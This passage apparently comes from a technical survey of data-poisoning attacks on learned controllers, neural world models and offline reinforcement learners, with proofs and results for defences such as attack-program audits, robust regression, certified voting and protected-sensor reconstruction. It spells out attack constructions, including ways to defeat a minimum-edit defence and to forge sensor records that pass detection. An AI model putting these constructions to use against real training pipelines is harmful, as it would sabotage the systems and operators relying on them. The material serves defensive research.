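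Suppose the real system is $s_{t+1}=1.2s_t+a_t$ and $\delta=-2$, so the altered records fit $s_{t+1}=-0.8s_t+a_t$. Gains between −0.2 and 1.8 stabilise the apparent system, but only gains between −2.2 and −0.2 stabilise the real one, so no gain stabilises both.

The result holds for both direct and indirect methods, and the attacker does not need to know the system's matrices or the learner's design method. The result assumes noise-free records and inputs varied enough to reveal the dynamics.

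Digge and colleagues also prove that an attack of this form with $|\delta|<2$ leaves at least one controller that stabilises both systems. This minimum shift of 2 applies only to edits that shift every eigenvalue equally, and only if the attack has to defeat every possible design method. A smaller shift may defeat a learner whose method is known. In the one-variable system, a learner that tries to bring the state to zero in a single step chooses $K=-(A+\delta)$. The real state is then multiplied by $-\delta$ at each step, so any shift with $|\delta|>1$ destabilises the system. Digge and colleagues suggest that shifting only the most vulnerable directions could require a much smaller change.

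The edits are large. With $\delta=-2$, the simplest attack changes each next state by twice the size of the current one. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with four state variables and 15 samples, this attack left every eigenvalue of the real controlled system outside the stable range. It also worked with measurement noise of up to 0.05, although higher noise required a larger $|\delta|$. In a version where the false states form one consistent trajectory, the changes grew exponentially over the recording.

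### Neural world models

A world model is a learned model, now usually a neural network, that predicts the results of actions so that an agent can compare plans before acting. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attack agents that keep training such a model on new records in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. They write the attack as a bilevel problem but call a direct solution intractable, because the attacker would have to choose which records to change and how, while predicting how each choice would affect the trained network.

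The attacker first looks for a world model that stays close to the real dynamics but leads the agent to plan badly. The attacker then changes some of the recorded next states so that training moves the network towards that model.

Most of their tests use an agent called TD-MPC2. Its world model had learned from a million accurate records before training on 5,000 more, of which the attacker could change at most 10%. The attacker knew the network's structure and weights. Hu and colleagues tried twelve simulated tasks, with ten runs of each:

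| Task | Score without attack | Loss from random comparison | Loss from poisoned records | Loss from replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 5% | 11% | 65% |
| Humanoid running | 584 | 3% | 12% | 68% |
| Dog walking | 798 | 1% | 6% | 34% |
| Dog running | 637 | 5% | 25% | 58% |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 1% | 4% | 54% |
| Pen twirling | 3,574 | 15% | 22% | 23% |
| Reaching | 743 | 11% | 18% | 45% |
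| Pushing | 1,784 | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| Soccer | 1,724 | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Lifting a cube | 193 | 8% | 9% | 30% |
| Picking up a cube | 161 | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Stacking cubes | 170 | 19% | 17% | 38% |

The poisoned records reduced the score by 4–25%, or 13% on average. In pushing and stacking, random changes made for comparison did more harm than the designed edits. Some results varied widely, such as in the reaching task, where the score after the attack averaged 606 with a standard deviation of 198.

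Hu and colleagues chose settings that kept the altered records close to accurate ones, and looser settings did more damage. When they kept the number of altered records fixed and added accurate ones, the attack weakened but still had an effect. They aimed only to lower performance, so the experiments do not show that an attacker could make such an agent learn a policy the attacker chose.

In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) alter images that a robot developer feeds into an already trained world model to generate practice data, leaving the model's own training records untouched. In a simulated navigation task with 5% of the starting images altered, the resulting policy performed normally until a trigger appeared, then tended to take the attacker's chosen action.

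The last column of the table gives the loss when Hu and colleagues directly replaced the agent's world model with the harmful one from their first stage. The average loss was 39%, three times the loss from the poisoned records. It may be that no set of 500 edits could change the network that much, or that their method missed one that could. Nobody can tell which without a lower bound on the size of a successful edit.

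The attacks in this section did damage even though they had no convex formulation, so the lack of one does not protect a learner. A failed search for an attack also does not prove that a learner is safe when nobody knows the smallest change to the records that would succeed.

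## Defences: what is proved and what has been tested

A defender can find the smallest reward edit that would succeed against a tabular learner by solving the attacker's convex program. The size of that edit measures how exposed the dataset is. Other defences change how the learner uses its data or check whether the data are genuine.

### Auditing a dataset with the attack program

A defender can run the attack program on the recorded rewards, with a small margin and a target policy that the learner should never adopt. The solution is the smallest change to the rewards that makes the learner adopt that policy. If the change is concentrated on one state-action pair, it can reveal that the pair has few records. The solver's dual weights indicate which states' gaps determine the size of the change. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic,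 2023) reports solving a closely related attack program for a chain of 100 states in 0.13 seconds on a laptop, so a defender could check a thousand target policies for a chain of that size in about two minutes.

A defender can also find the smallest edit that changes the policy at all, without naming a target. Under a fixed policy, the lead of the chosen action over each alternative is a linear function of the average rewards, so there is an explicit formula for the edit that closes it. In the two-state example, the lead of staying over moving in A is

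$$10\,\hat R(\text{A, stay})-\hat R(\text{A, move})-9\,\hat R(\text{B, stay})=1.$$

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 20 and the largest is 10, so closing this lead of 1 takes a change of at least 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 in ℓ1. The lead in B has the same form, so no smaller edit brings the policy to a tie. With 100 states and four actions, the defender must check 300 leads.

Now suppose the file holds 100 records of every pair except staying in B, which has only one. Lowering that one reward by just over 0.1 makes the learner leave B, and raising it by just over 0.11 makes the learner leave A. With 100 records of staying in B as well, the smallest ℓ1 edit would be 10, a hundred times larger. The defender can therefore use the audit to decide which records to collect or protect first.

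An audit is useful only if the data are clean. After the attack that swaps the rewards in the two-state example, the smallest ℓ∞ edit that changes the policy rises from 0.05 to 0.5. A defender who audited the poisoned data would measure ten times the robustness the learner had before the attack.

The defender also has to guess which policies an attacker would want, because the smallest edit that changes the learned policy may lead to a harmless one, and there are usually far too many policies to check them all. For the linear controller, the convex surrogate can overstate how much the data must be changed, so a low estimate is a reason for concern, but a high estimate doesn't rule out a smaller attack.

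### Working back from the altered rewards

Banihashem and colleagues designed a defence for a learner that has the altered rewards but not the original ones. The defence assumes that the attacker made the smallest ℓ2 change to the rewards that gives the target policy a fixed margin over every other policy. It also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that every policy visits every state.

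The learner can identify the target policy, because it is the only optimal one under the altered rewards. It can also work out which rival actions the attacker had to make less attractive, because they are tied for second place. An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible lowers each of these rivals only until it trails the target action by exactly the required margin.

One of their examples has a single state and seven actions. With a margin of 1, the attack changes three rewards:

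| Action | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 8 |
| Best action | 10 | 7 |
| Runner-up | 9 | 7 |

The attacker adds 5 to the target's reward and takes a total of 5 from the two rivals' rewards, so the three rewards sum to 22 before and after the attack. A learner that picks among the three actions with equal probability therefore earns 22/3, or about 7.33, on average under both sets of rewards. It loses 2.67 compared with the best action, while an undefended learner loses 7.

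For longer tasks, let $\psi^\pi$ be the list of discounted shares of time that an agent following $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair. The policy's score is then the inner product $\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle$. Write $\psi^\dagger$ for the target policy's list and $\psi^{s,a}$ for that of the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\Theta$ contains the pairs whose neighbours trail the target by exactly the margin, the possible original rewards are

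$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\bigl(\psi^{s,a}-\psi^\dagger\bigr),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge0,$$

where $\hat R$ now stands for the altered rewards.

The learner does not know the numbers $\alpha_{s,a}$, which can be arbitrarily large. To limit its worst-case loss, it has to choose a policy whose score does not fall as any of them grows. This gives a linear program over the lists $\psi$ that some policy can produce:

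$$\max_{\psi}\;\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\psi^{s,a}-\psi^\dagger,\,\psi\rangle\ge0\;\text{ for every }(s,a)\in\Theta.$$

The solution, usually a randomised policy, has the best possible worst-case score. The learner can calculate the policy's score under the altered rewards, and the score under the original rewards is guaranteed to be at least as high.

In a simulated chain of four states, the target policy scored −0.42 under the original rewards and the optimal policy 0.34. The defended learner scored 0.03, recovering about 59% of the loss. The defence also beat the target policy in a nine-state navigation task and in a version of Ma and colleagues' shortcut grid where actions sometimes fail, as long as the learner did not underestimate the attacker's margin. Computing the defence for a chain of 100 states took 1.83 seconds.

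Even with the guarantee, the defended learner may do no better than the attacker's target. In an earlier version of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) proved that when a condition on the policies' shares of time fails, the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the target under some original rewards. The condition holds when actions hardly affect which states come next, and the defence can then cut the loss roughly in half if it performs almost optimally under the altered rewards.

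### When the attacker does something else

The defence relies on the attack having been the cheapest one, in a known norm. Banihashem and colleagues worked out what happens as the learner knows less about the attacker's cost:

| What the learner knows about the cost | Is a guarantee possible? | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| It is the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm | Yes | Convex |
| It is some norm with finite $\alpha$ | Yes | NP-hard |
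| It is the ℓ∞ norm | Not for every dataset | NP-hard |
| It could be anything | No | – |

If the learner knows only that $\alpha$ is finite, it can still protect itself by choosing the best policy that never takes the target action. Such a policy also scores at least as well under the original rewards as under the altered ones. In the seven-action example, this guarantees a score of 7, slightly less than 7.33.

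An attacker who knows about the defence can exploit it by making a larger edit than necessary. If the example has an eighth action worth 0, the attacker can raise the target to 8 as before, lower the two good actions to 6.9 and raise the worthless one to 7. The worthless action is then the only one that trails the target by exactly the smallest gap, so the learner mixes the two equally. It expects at least 7.5 but earns 1.5, less than the 3 it would have earned by always choosing the target. This edit is about 52% larger in ℓ2 norm than the smallest successful attack.

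Noise can similarly interfere by breaking the ties. Banihashem and colleagues found that random changes to the rewards weakened the defence more when made after the attack than before it. Treating near-ties as ties helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score when there was no noise.

If the learner does not know the margin, it has to choose an upper limit on it. If the limit is below the attacker's margin, the learner adopts the target policy, so an attacker can defeat any fixed limit with a large enough margin, though this requires a larger change to the data. If the limit is too high and nobody has altered the data, the learner may abandon an optimal policy. Nika, Singla and Radanovic, in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat the problem as a repeated game in which the defender adjusts its parameter each round. Over $T$ rounds,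 the defender's shortfall relative to the best fixed parameter grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

### Losses that no learner can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make no assumption about the attacker's goal. The attacker may replace a fraction $f$ of the records with anything at all. They proved that in a linear MDP with $d$ features and $H$ steps, every learner loses an amount proportional to at least

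$$d\,H\,f$$

in the worst case, with substantial probability. In a tabular problem, $d=|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$. The bound holds even if the attacker edits only rewards and the learner chose how often to sample each pair.

In the proof, the attacker concentrates on the pair with the fewest records. Suppose there are 100,000 records spread over 400 pairs, and the attacker may alter 0.1% of them, or 100 records. Some pair has at most 250 records, so the attacker can alter at least 40% of that pair's records. Suppose also that rewards are 0 or 1, that this pair's recorded average is 0.7, and that the only alternative action reliably averages 0.5. The 0.7 may be genuine, or the attacker may have turned 100 zeros into ones, in which case the true average is 0.3. The learner sees the same file in both cases, and it loses 0.2 if it picks the action when the file is poisoned or rejects it when the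 file is genuine.

Collecting more records would not help, since the number the attacker could alter would grow in proportion. Reinforcement learning differs here from robust estimation of a single mean, where the unavoidable error does not grow with the number of dimensions. A reinforcement learner has to estimate many averages from one dataset, and the attacker can concentrate all the altered records on one of them.

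When the data cover all features well, learners can come close to the bound. Zhang and colleagues replaced ordinary least squares with a regression method that tolerates outliers and worked backwards from the last step of the task. As the number of records grows, the learner's loss falls to at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{(\sigma+H)\,H^2}{\xi}\,f,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\xi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, a measure of coverage. With the best possible coverage $\xi$ is about $1/d$, so the loss matches the lower bound except for extra factors of $H$. The method does not need to know $f$.

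With poorer coverage, the learner has to subtract a penalty from the value of actions it has little data on. The guaranteed bound on the loss then grows with $\sqrt f$, which is a hundred times as large as $f$ when 0.01% of the records are altered. The learner also needs an upper limit on $f$ in advance, and Zhang and colleagues proved that every method needs one.

The argument uses a choice between two actions. Suppose 1% of the records are for one action and all show a reward of 1, while the rest are for the other action and show an average reward of 0.5. A learner that does well on clean data must pick the action with the perfect record. But an attacker who can alter 1% of the records could have faked all of those rewards. If the action is really worth 0, the learner loses 0.5 by picking it, even though it had plenty of accurate data about the better action. An agent that is still collecting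 data could try the suspicious action again.

### What later algorithms improved

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Zhang, 2023) extends the guarantees beyond linear models by giving less weight to records where the learner's estimates are uncertain. It measures corruption by its total amount $\zeta$ instead of the fraction of altered records. For linear MDPs with $n$ episodes, the extra loss is proportional to $\zeta d/n$, which matches the known lower bound. The learner needs $\zeta$ as an input. Ye and Zhang state that the data need to cover only one good policy, but *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lists the result under full coverage. The result may therefore not remove the penalty for poor coverage that Zhang and colleagues found.

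Both approaches estimate values directly. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) is closer to the certainty-equivalence learner, because its algorithm fits a transition model by maximum likelihood. The algorithm weights the records by uncertainty and plans pessimistically instead of treating the fitted model as exact. With full coverage, total corruption $C$ adds a loss proportional to $C/n$, close to the lower bound. The paper presents its provable guarantees as the first for model-based learners whose transition data an attacker has corrupted.

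Earlier guarantees become meaningless when there are more features than records. Tran and colleagues showed that a learner can still do well if only $s$ of the $d$ features matter, even without knowing which ones. For data that cover one good policy, their bound grows with $\sqrt{sf}$, while Zhang and colleagues' bound grows with $\sqrt{df}$. With 10,000 features of which ten matter, $\sqrt{sf}$ is about 32 times smaller than $\sqrt{df}$. The most accurate regression method for this purpose is too slow to run on large problems, and the fast alternative has a weaker guarantee. These papers prove limits on how much a learner can lose without assuming that the attacker solves any particular optimisation problem.

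### Splitting the data and voting

Those bounds often leave their constants unspecified, so an operator cannot use them to calculate how many altered records a particular policy can withstand. Certified training gives such a number. The operator splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one learner on each, and lets the learners vote on the action in every state. Since each record belongs to only one part, altering it can change at most one vote per state, however extreme the new value is.

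Suppose 50 learners vote and the result in some state is 36 to 14. Each altered record can move one vote from the winner to its rival, which cuts the lead of 22 by 2. After ten alterations the winner still leads by 2, and the eleventh could produce a tie. The operator can therefore certify this choice against ten altered records.

*COPA* applied this approach to offline reinforcement learning in 2022 and was the first certification framework for poisoning in that setting. It counts poisoned trajectories, which are whole sequences of records. One kind of certificate covers the action chosen in a given state, and the other gives a lower bound on the total reward. The reward bound is harder to calculate because a single changed action can take the agent to states it would otherwise never have visited.

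Voting leaves each learner with only a fraction of the data. If the data is split into 50 parts, a state-action pair with fewer than 50 records is missing from at least one part. On Ma and colleagues' grid worlds, which have one record per pair, the method cannot work without some way to fill the gaps. The certificate also covers only attacks that alter a limited number of records, so it gives no protection against an attacker who changes every record slightly, as the ℓ2 attack on the simulated vehicle does.

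*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead uses differential privacy, a property of randomised training methods that limits how much any one record can affect the probabilities of the possible results. In its strictest form, changing one record multiplies each probability by at most $e^\tau$, and changing $k$ records by at most $e^{k\tau}$. If $\tau=0.1$ and total rewards cannot be negative, a policy trained on data with five altered records keeps at least 60% of its expected reward. With 50 altered records, the guarantee falls below 1%. The certificates cover both single actions and total reward, and apply to continuous as well as discrete problems.

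### Poisoned data that look genuine

In a tabular problem, a defender may be unable to detect and discard the alterations, because every table of rewards belongs to some possible decision process and an altered file need not contain any inconsistency. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson proved a similar result for linear systems without noise in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026). They assume that the control inputs and some sensor readings are in protected storage, and that an attacker can change the other readings at will.

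Suppose one cart has a protected position sensor and an unprotected velocity sensor, and a second cart differs only in that its unprotected sensor measures velocity plus position. If an attacker subtracts the position from each stored reading of the second cart's unprotected sensor, the resulting file is identical to an unaltered file from the first cart. A detector that accepts the unaltered file must therefore accept the poisoned one.

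Adding more sensors does not solve the problem, even if the defender knows that the attacker has altered only a few of them. An engineer with a model of how the sensors relate to the system could check the readings for contradictions, but a learner that has to infer those relations from the data cannot. Shinohara and colleagues also proved that unprotected readings cannot improve a controller's worst-case performance, so a designer who wants a guarantee against arbitrary alterations loses nothing by ignoring them.

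Statistical tests do not remove this limit. Tests on least-squares residuals check whether the differences between the data and the fitted model look like ordinary noise. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) showed that an attack can distort the estimate while the residuals still look like ordinary noise.

### Restoring a guarantee with protected data

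Shinohara and colleagues recover a guarantee with two extra assumptions. The protected readings must be enough to determine the system's full state, and the measurements that arrive while the controller is running must be genuine. The controller starts with only the protected data and adds a small random signal to its actions. Once the actions have varied enough, it learns how the unprotected sensors depend on recent actions and protected readings. It then applies this relation to the old file to work out the original readings and the attacker's changes, except in a short initial stretch.

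Shinohara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, using data-enabled predictive control, a direct method that plans from recorded trajectories. The attacker had subtracted the cart's position from 120 stored velocity readings. The ordinary controller became unstable in all 20 trials. A controller that ignored the velocity readings followed its commands but broke the speed limit. The new method broke the limit slightly at the start and respected it after reconstructing the data. Exact reconstruction is possible only without noise, and they leave noisy systems to future work.

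A defender can partly protect a reward file by comparing a random sample of its records with a trusted source, such as the original sensor logs. The ℓ1 attack on the simulated vehicle altered ten of 400 records, so checking 100 at random would expose it with a probability of about 95%. The first exact comparison would expose an attack that changes every record. Sampling works worst against attacks that change very few records, which are the ones voting handles best. For example, checking a quarter of the shortcut grid's 72 records would find its one altered reward only a quarter of the time.
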